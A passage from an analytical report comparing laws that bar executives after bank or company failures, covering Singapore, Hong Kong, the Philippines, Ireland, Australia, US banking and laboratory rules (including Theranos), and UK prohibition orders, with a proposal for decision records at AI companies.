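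Most of these difficulties arise because the authority has to reconstruct an argument from papers that people wrote for other purposes. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that organisations record the argument before they act. Their paper is mainly about companies that build advanced AI, but they want banks, hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to keep the same record. For each important decision it would state:

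- who supplied the evidence;
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
- who made the decision;
- whether anyone could still stop or undo it;
- what happened afterwards.

The record would also show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge, and who overrode it. An independent supervisor inside the company would read the full record. The public would see only a summary, without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without suffering for it. The challengers' pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead.

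If something went badly wrong, a public review would judge how the company made the decision, not how it turned out. Reviewers would ask whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. These questions are less vulnerable to hindsight than the question of whether the danger was obvious.

Rosenbacke and colleagues say the record is meant to stop decisions disappearing into committees, not to hold one person responsible for a whole institution's failure. They did not design it to decide who should be barred, but it would suit a warning defence well because it would establish when the warning was given, who received it and how they responded before anyone's career was at risk. Moore's dispute with Ellis would have been much easier to resolve if his objection had been on file before the board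 approved its sales plans.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. A company could log a real challenge after making the decision, so the record would show dissent that could not have changed it. If the record has no consequences, in the paper's phrase, "the name is decoration". But too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. A complex failure may not trace back to one decision or one person, and a detailed record can reveal a company's vulnerabilities to its enemies.

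Another difficulty is that AI companies do not yet have a supervisor of the kind the paper describes. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to start by keeping and publishing records voluntarily, and leave a binding contract and legislation for later. Until then the company would hold its own files, the same arrangement that made HBOS's minutes hard to rely on. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the theories behind their measures do not establish that the measures will work. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

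Using the record to decide who is barred would create another problem, which the paper does not discuss. If every decision needs a challenger, companies will appoint people to the role, and those people will have an objection on record for every decision they were assigned, whatever they believed. The authority should give less weight to an objection that was part of someone's job than to one from an executive who stood to gain from the plan.

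A record also works only for choices that somebody recognises as decisions. The paper notes that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and recommends recording the earlier ones too. Banks have the same difficulty. Hornby told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he had never voted against HBOS's growing reliance on borrowing from the financial markets. That reliance built up over years of lending, and he may never have had a chance to vote against it.

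## Laws under which the failure itself triggers the bar

Hong Kong had a rule close to Turner's more than 40 years before RBS failed. Its 1964 banking law barred anyone who had helped to run a failed bank from working at another without official consent. Britain dropped its own presumption in 2013, but several countries bar people because their firm failed, without requiring proof that they were at fault. Some of these bars apply to banks, others to ordinary companies, and an American one to medical laboratories.

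### Consent to return to banking

Singapore's *Banking Act* (Singapore Statutes Online), as it stood in January 2012, barred certain people from acting as directors of a local bank without the written consent of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. The bar applied to anyone who had been a director of a licensed bank, or "directly concerned in the management of" one, if a court had wound up the bank or the bank had lost its licence. It also applied to undischarged bankrupts and people convicted of fraud. Breaking the rule could bring a fine of S$125,000, three years in prison or both.

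The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) does not have to show that the person contributed to the failure. The section also does not specify what an applicant must prove, so an executive who had opposed the risks would not know whether that mattered. The section lets a director appeal to a minister if MAS orders a bank to remove them, but it provides no such appeal against a refusal of consent.

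The section has no look-back period and no expiry date. If a manager left a Singapore bank in 1995 and a court wound it up in 2025, the manager would, under the section as worded, need MAS's consent for a directorship 30 years after leaving. Someone who joined a month before the winding-up to try to rescue the bank would need it too. MAS can correct both results by consenting, so the rule's fairness depends heavily on how MAS uses its discretion.

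The bar is now in section 54 of the Act. According to Legal Wires' *Banking Act 1970*, the section also restricts executive officers, and a neighbouring section requires every director of a local bank to have MAS's approval. MAS could therefore reject a failed bank's director even without the bar. The bar matters more for a director who already sits on a second bank's board when the first bank fails, because it forbids them to "continue to act" without consent. Otherwise, MAS would need grounds to remove that director, such as failing to carry out their duties.

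Singapore extended the idea beyond banks in its Financial Services and Markets Act 2022. Under section 48, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Disqualification or removal of director or executive officer of relevant financial institution*, an institution must get consent before it hires a former executive of a failed firm. The section covers failures abroad as well as in Singapore, and an institution that appoints someone without consent faces a fine of up to S$250,000. An institution would probably need consent to hire a former executive of Silicon Valley Bank, but it would not need consent to hire one from Credit Suisse merely because UBS had to rescue that bank.

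The section also covers institutions that lose their approval for reasons unrelated to solvency. In 2016 MAS announced that it would withdraw BSI Bank's status as a merchant bank over serious breaches of money laundering rules. Such a withdrawal would now put the firm's former managers on the list, including any not involved in the breaches.

Hong Kong's rule covers lower-ranking jobs. Section 73 of an older edition of its *Banking Ordinance* (1964) required former directors and managers of a failed institution to get consent before becoming employees of another. Read literally, the section required a former head of lending to get permission to work as a cashier. The maximum penalty was a fine of HK$100,000 and 12 months in prison.

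Legislators later narrowed the group. The original wording covered anyone "concerned in the management" of the failed institution. Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Banking (Amendment) Ordinance 2001* (2001) replaced this with "a chief executive or manager", while directors remained on the list. It defined managers as the people principally responsible for particular activities, including:

- the main lines of business, such as retail banking and treasury;
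- the accounts;
- the systems that control risk;
- computer systems;
- internal audit;
- compliance with the law.

This is more precise than a general reference to management, and it covers powerful executives who are not on the board. But it also covers the heads of risk and audit, even if they lacked the authority to stop anything.

Under the 2001 text, chief executives and directors needed the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's consent whether or not the bar applied, and the authority had to refuse it unless satisfied that the candidate was fit and proper. Banks only had to notify the authority when they appointed other managers, so section 73 gave it control over lower posts that it did not normally approve. Unlike the Singapore section, section 73 came with a right to appeal refusals.

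When the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991, after investigators exposed fraud in the group, its Hong Kong subsidiary closed too. A Hong Kong court ordered the subsidiary wound up in 1992. As section 73 is worded, the subsidiary's former managers then needed consent to work at another bank, even if they had known nothing about fraud elsewhere in the group.

No reported case appears to show either regulator granting or refusing consent because of a bank's failure. Large banks seldom fail in either place, and applicants who expect a refusal may never apply. Without such cases, it is hard to tell whether the consent requirement is a real obstacle or a formality.

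Malaysia's *Banking and Financial Institutions Act 1989*, since replaced, came closer to setting a test for people who applied to return. It barred anyone who had managed a licensed institution that lost its licence, or any corporation that a court had wound up, in Malaysia or abroad. A minister could let them return if the central bank recommended it and they met criteria listed in a schedule to the Act. Applicants can argue their case more easily under fixed criteria than under unlimited discretion, but covering every corporation wound up by a court would have put former managers of failed shops and factories under the same suspicion as bankers.

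### The Philippine watchlist

The Philippine central bank, the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas (BSP), keeps a list of people who may not become directors or officers of the institutions it supervises. One file holds permanent disqualifications and another holds temporary ones (Chipongian, 2020, *BSP eases 'watch list' time on erring bankers*). The files are confidential, but a bank can ask about a candidate if the candidate agrees.

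Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *BSP Circular No. 584* (2007) set out how officials should deal with the directors and officers of a closed bank:

1. If there is no evidence, complaint or pending case against a person, the supervisors recommend that the Monetary Board, the BSP's governing body, clear them.
2. If there is evidence of an irregularity, the supervisors recommend an investigation and a place on the temporary list until it ends.
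3. If there is only a pending case or complaint, the person also goes on the temporary list once the Board agrees.
4. If the investigation clears the person, the supervisors recommend removal from the list.
5. If it finds the person responsible for the closure, they recommend a permanent disqualification.

Anyone facing disqualification normally had 15 days to explain, with evidence, why they should not be barred. If they did not reply, the supervisors decided based on the evidence they had. Even a person who was cleared needed the Board's approval before taking another post.

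The procedure is milder than Turner's rule because a director with a clean file does not have to prove anything. A director who said nothing while the bank took ruinous risks could be cleared if nobody complained and the risks were legal. But it treats complaints more harshly, since an unproven allegation can keep someone out of the industry until officials resolve it.

Temporary disqualification could therefore last a long time. Chipongian reports that the rules set no definite period for it until February 2020, when the BSP began letting people apply for removal after five years, or earlier if a court or regulator cleared them. *BSP tightens rules on disqualification, watchlisting of bank execs* (Agcaoili, 2020) reports that the same reform kept the permanent ban for anyone the Monetary Board found "culpable for the bank's closure". That ban is fault-based, because the Board first has to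 decide who was to blame.

The BSP changed the temporary list again in December 2025. According to Miranda and Santos in *Amendments to the Rules on Disqualification of Directors and Officers*, the list includes people involved in a bank's closure who are awaiting clearance. Their disqualification now starts when the BSP notifies them and normally ends automatically after five years. The change also benefits people who were already on the list.

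Automatic removal does not apply to people with a pending case, people under investigation by the BSP's lawyers, or people whose fitness the Monetary Board still doubts. If the BSP notifies a director in June 2026, the disqualification should end in June 2031, but a disgruntled shareholder could stop the automatic removal by suing in May 2031. The director would then have to apply for removal, with proof that the case had ended in his or her favour. A better rule would ignore late claims unless a judge or official had found some substance in them.

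The five-year limit also means that a director who was partly to blame can return without any finding if nobody opens a case in time, whereas under the old rules the authorities' delay hurt the director. That risk seems worth accepting to avoid indefinite bans, especially as the BSP can still assess the person's fitness for the next post.

### Irish restriction orders

Irish company law has the clearest rebuttable presumption of the laws considered here. Section 819 of the Companies Act 2014 applies to people who were directors of an insolvent company when its winding up began or in the 12 months before. The court must restrict them for five years unless it is satisfied of three things:

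- the director "acted honestly and responsibly" in running the company;
- the director cooperated with the liquidator as far as could reasonably be expected;
- there is no other reason why a restriction would be just and equitable.

The director carries the burden of proof on the main question, so a liquidator does not have to prove dishonesty or incompetence, and a director who leaves the court unsure can lose. Even an honest director can lose for behaving irresponsibly.

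In *La Moselle Clothing v Soualhi* (1998), an Irish judge listed five matters for courts to consider under an earlier version of the section, and the Supreme Court later approved the list. A court should consider how far the director complied with company law and whether he or she was incompetent enough to be irresponsible. It should also consider the director's responsibility for the insolvency and for the shortfall in the company's assets, and whether the director showed a lack of commercial probity or proper standards.

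These questions combine parts of the British proposals. The Treasury's 2012 test centred on a director's responsibility for the insolvency, while the wider inquiry into conduct allows a director to rely on warnings. But a director who never saw any danger can also pass by keeping proper accounts, paying attention and making reasonable decisions. This helps people whose sensible business failed because a large customer went bankrupt.

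Within six months of being appointed, the liquidator must report on the directors' conduct to the Corporate Enforcement Authority, the state agency that enforces company law. Between three and five months after the report, the liquidator must ask the court to restrict every director, unless the authority has relieved the liquidator of that duty. A liquidator who ignores this duty commits an offence.

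The authority's power to grant relief keeps the presumption from sending too many cases to court. Directors who appear to have behaved well may never have to defend themselves, so the reversed burden matters mainly to those an official has declined to excuse. The 2014 Act also lets directors accept the restriction in a written undertaking instead of going to court. This saves money, but a director who cannot afford a hearing might accept a restriction that a judge would have refused to impose.

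A restriction is milder than a ban, because the person can still be a director of a private company with at least €100,000 of paid-up share capital, or of a public limited company with at least €500,000. These minimums are meant to make investors put substantial money behind a director whose last company left debts. The sums are trivial for a bank, so the restriction would not keep a failed banker out of another bank. Only the financial regulator could do that, by refusing to approve the appointment.

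The 12-month period would also have missed the people most closely associated with Ireland's worst bank failure. Anglo Irish Bank's chairman and chief executive resigned in December 2008, the month before the government nationalised the bank, and its successor did not enter liquidation until February 2013. The earlier law also used a 12-month period, so on its wording the restriction could have applied to the directors who ran the bank after its nationalisation but not to those who led it before the crash.

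### Australian disqualification after two failures

Australia requires two failures but then allows a complete ban from managing companies. Under section 206D of the Corporations Act, the companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), applies to a court, which can disqualify someone for up to 20 years. The court must be satisfied that the way the companies were run was at least partly responsible for their failure, and that disqualification is justified. The failures allow ASIC to apply, but they do not create a presumption against the person.

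Section 206F is closer to Turner's rule. ASIC can impose a ban of up to five years itself, through the following steps:

1. Within seven years, two companies go into liquidation while the person is an officer, or within 12 months of the person leaving.
2. A liquidator reports on each company's inability to pay its debts.
3. ASIC gives the person a notice requiring them to demonstrate why it should not disqualify them.
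4. The person has a chance to be heard.
5. ASIC decides whether disqualification is justified, and the person can ask a tribunal to review the decision.

The notice makes the person answer for the failures before ASIC has proved misconduct. ASIC must still be satisfied that a ban is justified, so the notice does not shift the whole burden of proof. ASIC can consider how the person managed the companies and whether a ban would be in the public interest. A record of opposing reckless decisions would be relevant to both, although neither section mentions warnings.

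ASIC must also consider whether the companies were related, which reduces the unfairness of counting one collapse twice because a business operated through two companies. The check is sensible, but it leaves unclear how to treat cases between a single failed enterprise and a series of companies that one person sets up and abandons.

The process depends on liquidators' reports, and a company that has failed badly may have no money left to pay for one. ASIC therefore runs a fund that can pay liquidators to investigate companies with few or no assets. Without the fund, a director could make a ban less likely by leaving the company with too little money to pay for an investigation.

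These rules suit traders who repeatedly leave creditors unpaid. A second insolvency is useful evidence of incompetence because it is less likely to be bad luck. Suppose a competent director has a 10% chance of an insolvency in a given period, an incompetent one has a 40% chance, and each director's failures are independent. An incompetent director is then four times as likely as a competent one to fail in one period, and 16 times as likely to fail in two. In a recession the failures are not independent, so the second adds much less evidence.

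### American laboratories and Theranos

The American laboratory rule is the harshest of these laws because generally nobody can exempt the people it bars. Laboratories that test patient samples need a federal certificate. Under section 263a of title 42 of the United States Code, anyone who has owned or operated a laboratory that loses its certificate may not own or operate another for two years after the revocation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, regulates these laboratories.

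A laboratory triggers the bar by failing to meet the conditions for doing the work, so even a profitable laboratory can trigger it. CMS needs grounds to revoke the certificate but does not have to prove that each owner or operator was personally at fault. The regulations treat a laboratory's director as an operator if the director oversees the whole operation and has primary responsibility for reliable results. Since one person can direct several laboratories, a revocation at one can end that person's work at the others.

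The rule proved too harsh for mistakes in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends a laboratory samples to check its accuracy. The laboratory must handle these samples like patients' samples, but must not send them to another laboratory. Some laboratories routinely sent certain patients' samples elsewhere for further tests, so staff who followed the usual procedure could send a proficiency sample too. At the time, the law required CMS to revoke a laboratory's certificate for at least a year if the laboratory had intentionally sent a proficiency sample to another laboratory, and officials did not have to show that anyone had meant to cheat.

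Revocation triggered the two-year ban, so a hospital group with 20 laboratories could in principle lose control of the other 19 because of one employee's mistake. Courts had little discretion to grant relief. In *Wade Pediatrics v Department of Health and Human Services* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld a revocation against an Oklahoma clinic that had sent proficiency samples to a hospital laboratory.

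Congress responded with the Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act of 2012, which made revocation for these referrals optional instead of mandatory and allowed officials to substitute a lighter penalty for the two-year ban. The ban still follows automatically if CMS revokes a certificate for another reason, such as inaccurate testing.

CMS moved to apply the stricter part of the rule to Theranos, a Californian company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. CMS inspected the company's laboratory in Newark, California, in late 2015 and found problems that put patients in immediate danger. In July 2016 CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate, which would have barred Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive, from owning or operating any laboratory for two years. The ban also threatened the company's other laboratory, in Arizona, which had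 the same owner.

Theranos appealed and announced in October 2016 that it would close its laboratories. In an April 2017 settlement, CMS withdrew the revocation and reduced the financial penalty to $30,000, and Theranos promised not to own or operate a laboratory for two years. The company accepted a restriction like the one in the statute, but withdrawing the revocation removed the trigger for an automatic ban on Holmes. An automatic ban can therefore still be negotiated away if the authority can negotiate over the event that triggers it.

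The case also shows that the rule could bar someone who had given a warning. Adam Rosendorff directed the Theranos laboratory until late 2014. He later testified at Holmes's trial that he had raised concerns about the accuracy of the tests and had warned her before the 2013 public launch that the company was not ready. He also kept copies of company e-mails. If CMS had completed the revocation, a literal reading of the statute could have barred him as a former operator. He would have had a strong claim to Turner's exemption, but the laboratory law had no such exemption.

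### Where a warning would count

| Law | Trigger | Who can excuse the person | Length | Possible use of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, banks | Court winding-up or loss of licence | MAS | No limit | Relevant only if MAS chooses to consider it |
| Hong Kong, banks | Court winding-up or loss of licence | The Monetary Authority, or an appeal body | No limit | Relevant only if the authority or appeal body considers it |
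| Philippines, banks | Closure, while awaiting clearance | The Monetary Board | Normally five years, or permanent if culpable | May help to show the person was not responsible |
| Ireland, companies | Insolvent winding-up | The court | Five years | May help to show responsible conduct |
| Australia, section 206F | Two insolvent companies | ASIC, or a tribunal on review | Up to five years | May help to show that a ban is not justified |
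| United States, laboratories | Revocation of the certificate | Nobody, except in sample-referral cases | Two years | None in most cases |

None of these laws names a prior warning as a defence. All start from an event that leaves an official record, and most then let a regulator or court consider the individual's case. They show that a bar triggered by failure can work as law without a warning defence, but they provide no precedent for that defence, which is the most distinctive part of Turner's proposal.

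Leaving warnings out of the test gives directors less reason to fill the files with objections meant to protect themselves, which is an advantage. A cautious memo helps an Irish director somewhat, but the director cannot rely on it to escape a restriction if the accounts were badly kept or the company kept taking deposits it could not honour. However, directors also have less reason to speak up, because one who ran the company carefully and never objected to anything may do just as well in court.

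Turner's test could be combined with the Irish one. After a failure, the presumption would apply unless the executive proved responsible conduct, and having opposed the dangerous decisions would be one way to prove it. Executives who had dealt with the risks in their own area would not need to produce a memo of protest, but one who had approved the takeover that caused the failure would struggle to prove responsible conduct without evidence of dissent. Deciding a case would take longer than checking for a recorded objection, but the test would be much fairer to executives who had nothing to oppose.

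Congress had to soften the American laboratory ban because it treated a clerical mistake like a deliberate fraud, which is a reason to keep some discretion in any such rule. But discretion can also leave executives unable to prepare, as under the Singapore section, which does not describe the test they must meet. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would solve much of that problem without making the ban automatic.

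## Laws under which the regulator must prove fault

American banking regulators can ban people from the industry for life, whether or not their bank has failed, but they must prove that the person was at fault. Britain and Switzerland also require proof of fault, though they define it differently. Under these laws, directors do not have to answer for a failure they did nothing to cause. After 2008, however, regulators used the laws to ban few of the people who had led failed banks.

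### What an American regulator must prove

Section 1818(e) of title 12 of the United States Code lets a regulator remove someone from a bank and prohibit them from taking part in the affairs of any federally insured bank. It covers directors, officers, other employees and controlling shareholders, as well as some outside lawyers and accountants. According to the FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), a manual for the agency's staff, the regulator must prove at least one item from each row of this table.

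| Element | Ways to prove it |
|---|---|
| Misconduct | The person broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator; engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice; or breached a fiduciary duty, such as the duty of loyalty to the bank |
| Effect | The bank lost money or probably will; depositors' interests suffered or could have; or the person gained |
| Culpability | The person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness |

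The regulator only has to show that its case is more likely true than not, but culpability is still hard to prove. Wilful disregard means deliberately doing something known to be abnormally risky for the bank. Continuing disregard means repeatedly taking such a risk when it is obvious. The manual compares the standard to recklessness, and courts have held that negligence is not enough.

Suppose a chief executive doubles a bank's lending to property developers, in breach of the bank's own limits, and the bank fails because of those loans. The regulator could probably prove misconduct and effect. If examiners had told her twice to stop, it would also have good evidence of disregard. But if every local competitor was doing the same and nobody had objected, she might avoid a ban.

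Warnings therefore matter under American law, but mostly as evidence against the people who ignored them. Under the manual, staff should consider whether someone failed to heed outside auditors or regulators. The manual's list is not exhaustive, so a risk officer's memo could also help to prove that the chief executive knew of the danger. This gives executives less reason to write memos to protect themselves than Turner's rule would, but it also gives their bosses a reason to avoid receiving warnings in writing.

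The manual also warns staff not to infer culpability from a job title. An officer may write a careful analysis of a loan but have no control over what the board sees before it votes. A presumption of culpability for everyone of a certain rank could apply to that officer, who would then have to prove that he had little power.

A ban lasts for life unless the authorities agree to change or end it. They can let the banned person cast a single shareholder vote, take a particular job at one bank, or return to banking without restrictions. Applicants must show that they are fit to work in a bank, would not endanger it and would not damage public confidence. The FDIC considers how serious the misconduct was, whether the applicant has repaid any losses, and how the applicant has behaved since. It does not accept the argument that the original ban was wrong.

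### Calcutt's two bans

Harry Calcutt ran Northwestern Bank in Michigan from 2000 to 2013. Its largest group of borrowers owed it $38m, about 47% of its core capital, and defaulted on every loan, Banking Dive reported. The FDIC accused Calcutt of approving unsafe transactions with these borrowers and hiding the nature of those transactions from the board and regulators. It began the case in 2013 and held a hearing in 2015.

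In 2018, before the official who heard Calcutt's case had issued a recommendation, the Supreme Court ruled in *Lucia v. SEC* that the SEC had appointed its in-house judges unconstitutionally. Calcutt so received a second hearing, and in 2020 the FDIC banned him for life and fined him $125,000. Judge Boggs's opinion for the appeals court in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2022) upheld both sanctions.

By then the argument was about causation, because the statute requires the harmful effect to occur "by reason of" the misconduct. The FDIC thought this did not require proximate cause, which exists when the harm is a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of the misconduct. The appeals court disagreed, according to ABA Banking Journal (2023), but upheld the ban two to one because it thought the evidence was strong enough anyway. WBK's *Supreme Court Reverses Ruling Affirming FDIC Sanctions Against Former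 CEO* adds that the court did not think Calcutt had proximately caused $6.4m of the losses.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2023 without hearing oral argument. It held that the appeals court, having found legal errors, should have sent the case back to the FDIC instead of weighing the evidence itself. The government's lawyers agreed with Calcutt on this point. The Court did not find him innocent.

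The FDIC banned him again in April 2026. Orrick's *FDIC reaffirms prohibition order and penalty for former bank executive* (2026) reports that the agency now found he had proximately caused three kinds of harm:

- a $30,000 loss on a loan;
- an unwarranted dividend from which he benefited;
- all or part of $6.443m in losses on the loan portfolio.

Calcutt blamed the wider economy for the losses, but the FDIC called his misconduct a "direct, substantial, and foreseeable" cause. Its finding on the $6.443m is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's earlier view. The two smaller items may be enough, because the statute sets no minimum loss. The FDIC also did not have to prove that Calcutt had caused his bank to fail. The bank, Northwestern, did not fail, and another bank bought it for $121m in 2014. A law that required proof of what caused a failure would be much harder to enforce.

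The procedure nevertheless took 13 years to produce a ban, which Calcutt is still contesting. Orrick (2025) describes proceedings against another bank chief executive that began in 2014 and were still in the courts in August 2025. A dispute over the judge's appointment had forced the FDIC to restart part of the process.

### Whether regulators can judge their own cases

Calcutt's latest challenge relies on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the securities regulator could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges. The Constitution guarantees a jury in the kinds of case that common-law courts used to hear, but not in equity, the separate body of law under which judges decided cases alone and issued orders such as injunctions. Congress can also assign disputes over "public rights" to agencies, but the Supreme Court has never fully defined these rights.

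The FDIC told Calcutt that a prohibition order is an equitable remedy and that federal deposit insurance involves public rights. Two appeals courts have accepted the public-rights argument in similar cases. In *Ortega v. OCC* (2025), the Fifth Circuit held that enforcement by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, protects the wider financial system and does not need a jury (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

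The other case concerned Frank Bonan, who chaired Grand Rivers Community Bank in Illinois. Judge Scudder (2026), in *Bonan v. FDIC*, described a $1.25m loan that the board approved in December 2015 to a company that did not yet legally exist. The two men behind it worked for Bonan and together earned $89,000 a year, while the repayments came to about $93,000. Part of the loan was set aside to pay the rent that would cover the first repayments.

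Bonan first voted for the loan, then abstained. The chief financial officer voted for it and later testified that he had followed Bonan's instructions because he feared for his job. A bar that excused anyone with a recorded abstention would have exempted Bonan but still applied to his subordinate. The FDIC looked at what each had done, banned Bonan and fined him $105,000 over the loan.

The Seventh Circuit upheld the ban on 12 August 2026. It found that the prohibition on unsafe or unsound practices had no equivalent in the common law of 1789, and that breach of fiduciary duty had been a matter for equity. But it described the question as "a close and challenging call", because the Constitution gives federal courts power over cases in equity as well as law.

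In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *Intuit v. FTC*, an advertising case, that an agency could not itself decide a case about private rights, even though the agency had issued an order and not a fine. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) notes that the court's reasoning did not depend on the right to a jury. If the Supreme Court applied that reasoning to banking, regulators could not justify deciding bans in-house by calling them equitable. The Fifth Circuit's own decision in *Ortega* still protects such bans in the states that court covers.

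The Supreme Court has agreed to hear *Sun Valley*, a case about penalties against a farm, and its decision may clarify what counts as a public right. Calcutt's case is pending in the Sixth Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has filed a brief supporting him (*Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp*, 2026). The Chamber wanted the court to cancel both the fine and the ban, according to *Chamber Urges 6th Circ. To Rule Against FDIC In Penalty Row* (Jarvis, 2026). If the FDIC loses, such bans might not end, but regulators would probably have to seek them in court, at greater cost.

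### How many bank failures led to a ban

Between 2008 and 2012, 465 American banks failed, costing the deposit insurance fund $86.6bn. *Enforcement Actions and Professional Liability Claims Against Institution-Affiliated Parties and Individuals* (2014), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Federal Reserve and Treasury, counted the consequences for individuals up to September 2013.

| Action against individuals | Failed banks affected | Share of the 465 |
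|---|---|---|
| Any regulatory order | 87 | 19% |
| Removal or prohibition order | 75 | 16% |
| Fine | 42 | 9% |
| FDIC damages claim against directors or officers, finished or pending | 154 | 33% |

Regulators were still considering orders at another 59 failed banks. If all of those cases had succeeded, the share of failed banks with any order would have risen to only 31%. Regulators' record was better than in the previous banking crisis, when they banned people at 6% of the banks that failed between 1985 and 1995.

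The 128 bans included 106 directors and officers. Most of the others were employees such as tellers and branch managers. If each failed bank had ten directors and senior executives, Turner's presumption would have covered 4,650 people. The gap between 106 and 4,650 shows how much reversing the burden of proof would change, but it doesn't measure how many guilty executives avoided a ban, because many of the 4,650 would have deserved to escape the presumption.

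American law was better at banning dishonest bankers than at banning the reckless ones who did more to cause their banks to fail. Most of the bans involved personal dishonesty, such as embezzlement, forged documents or false accounts, and very few rested only on disregard for the bank's safety. But when the Offices of Inspector General examined why banks had failed, they most often blamed rapid growth in commercial property lending, often combined with poor risk management.

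Regulators told the inspectors general that strict standards were appropriate because a ban takes away someone's livelihood. Poor supervision made those standards harder to meet. Supervisors often had not challenged risky behaviour until a bank's finances deteriorated, so they had less evidence that its managers had continued despite being challenged. Agency lawyers could also be reluctant to bring a weak case that might set a bad precedent. The inspectors general recommended that regulators work out how examiners' findings could support bans for disregard, and the FDIC's manual now contains guidance on this.

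After two large failures, former directors and officers agreed to bans. Downey Savings had issued many mortgages whose payments did not cover the interest, so the debt grew. In June 2012 four of its former directors and officers accepted life bans, and the FDIC recovered $31.9m from them and several colleagues. The FDIC released seven others from any regulatory order. The former chairman and chief executive of IndyMac accepted a ban that December and separately settled a lawsuit for $12m. Negotiation avoided years of litigation, but no judge decided whether the lending itself justified a ban.

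The Federal Reserve was especially inactive, banning four people at two of the 49 failed banks it had supervised. Lin and Menand (2022), in *The Banker Removal Power*, found that the Fed had never removed a senior executive from any of the major American banks that had admitted repeated lawbreaking. They argue that Congress created the removal power in order to bring senior bankers' interests closer to the public's.

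### Attempts to widen the American power

Section 213 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a separate ban for senior executives and directors of large financial companies. The ban applies only if the FDIC takes over the company under a special procedure in the same Act. The regulator must prove misconduct and the same kind of culpability as under section 1818(e). It must also prove that the person gained from the misconduct, whereas under section 1818(e) it could instead prove a loss to the bank. A ban lasts at least two years.

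A firm's failure triggers Section 213, but that does not make the section easier to use. Regulators have never used the special procedure it depends on, so nobody has been banned under it. They closed Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic under the ordinary law for failed banks.

Those failures led to a more ambitious proposal, the RECOUP Act, which the Senate Banking Committee approved by 21 votes to 2 in June 2023. It would have let regulators ban senior executives of banks with at least $10bn in assets who failed to set up or oversee proper systems for controlling and reporting risk. That standard seems closer to negligence than to recklessness. It would have suited cases where managers neglected an obvious danger without lying about it, though the regulator would still have had to prove the neglect.

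The full Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the wider ban power has not become law. In 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Failed Executives Clawback Act, which Consumer Finance Monitor describes as a bill to recover executives' pay rather than ban them.

### British prohibition orders

A British regulator can make a prohibition order against anyone it considers not fit and proper, whether or not that person holds an approved post. The regulator must justify its view, and the person can take the case to the Upper Tribunal. An order has no fixed length, but the person can ask the regulator to change or revoke it.

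The British power is wider than the American one because the fit-and-proper test covers competence as well as honesty. The FSA used it in 2012 against Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending at HBOS. It fined him £500,000 and banned him from senior posts at British banks, building societies, insurers and investment firms because he had pursued rapid growth without adequate controls. Losses in his division had helped ruin the bank, so his case is the closest thing to a ban for the kind of risk-taking that worried Turner.

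The bans at Northern Rock, which the government nationalised in February 2008, followed the American pattern. The FSA banned its deputy chief executive, David Baker, its finance director, David Jones, and its credit director, Richard Barclay, over misleading figures that understated problem mortgages. The bank had failed because it relied on borrowing from markets that stopped lending to it. The FSA did not ban Adam Applegarth, the chief executive who had led that strategy.

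| Bank | Banned from senior posts | Not banned |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | Baker, Jones and Barclay | Applegarth |
| HBOS | Cummings | Crosby, Hornby and Stevenson |
| RBS | Nobody, though Cameron agreed to stay out of the industry | Goodwin |

The chief executives of all three banks avoided a ban. At RBS, this was because the FSA could not prove personal fault. At HBOS, it did not investigate most of the leaders in time. A chief executive's decisions usually pass through committees and professional advisers, so they are harder to treat as one person's misconduct than false figures are. The people with the most influence over a bank's strategy may therefore be the least likely to be barred under a law that requires proof of fault.

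Later cases suggest that British regulators became somewhat more willing to act. After the Co-operative Bank nearly collapsed in 2013, the PRA fined and banned its former chief executive, Barry Tootell, and its former head of corporate lending, Keith Alderson. In 2018 the FCA banned the bank's former chairman, Paul Flowers, for personal misconduct rather than the bank's losses.

### The review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime

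The statements of responsibility that should help regulators in such cases are part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Under this regime, regulators approve the most senior staff, and firms certify the fitness of others whose work could cause serious harm. In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA began consulting on how to reduce the regime's cost, and the government wanted to halve its administrative burden.

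The regulators proposed changes to their own rules, including more time for firms to find a permanent replacement when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. The Treasury proposed larger changes:

- take the certification rules out of legislation, so that regulators could replace them with something more flexible;
- reduce the number of senior posts that need approval in advance;
- let firms fill some posts by notifying the regulator.

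The regulators aimed to finish their part by mid-2026, while the Treasury's changes needed legislation. The proposals did not change the legal test for prohibition orders or revive the abandoned presumption of responsibility.

The plan to reduce advance approvals matters most for a post-failure bar. If a firm only has to notify the regulator, a former director of a failed bank can start work before anyone considers the failure, and the regulator must then act to remove them. Keeping advance approval for people who had led a failed bank would avoid this with little extra burden, because few people would need it.

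### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

In January 2025 the FDIC sued six former officers and 11 former directors of Silicon Valley Bank. It accused them of mismanaging the bank's bond investments and letting the bank pay its parent company a $294m dividend when the bank was already in trouble. The suit seeks damages, so a win would not by itself bar anyone from banking.

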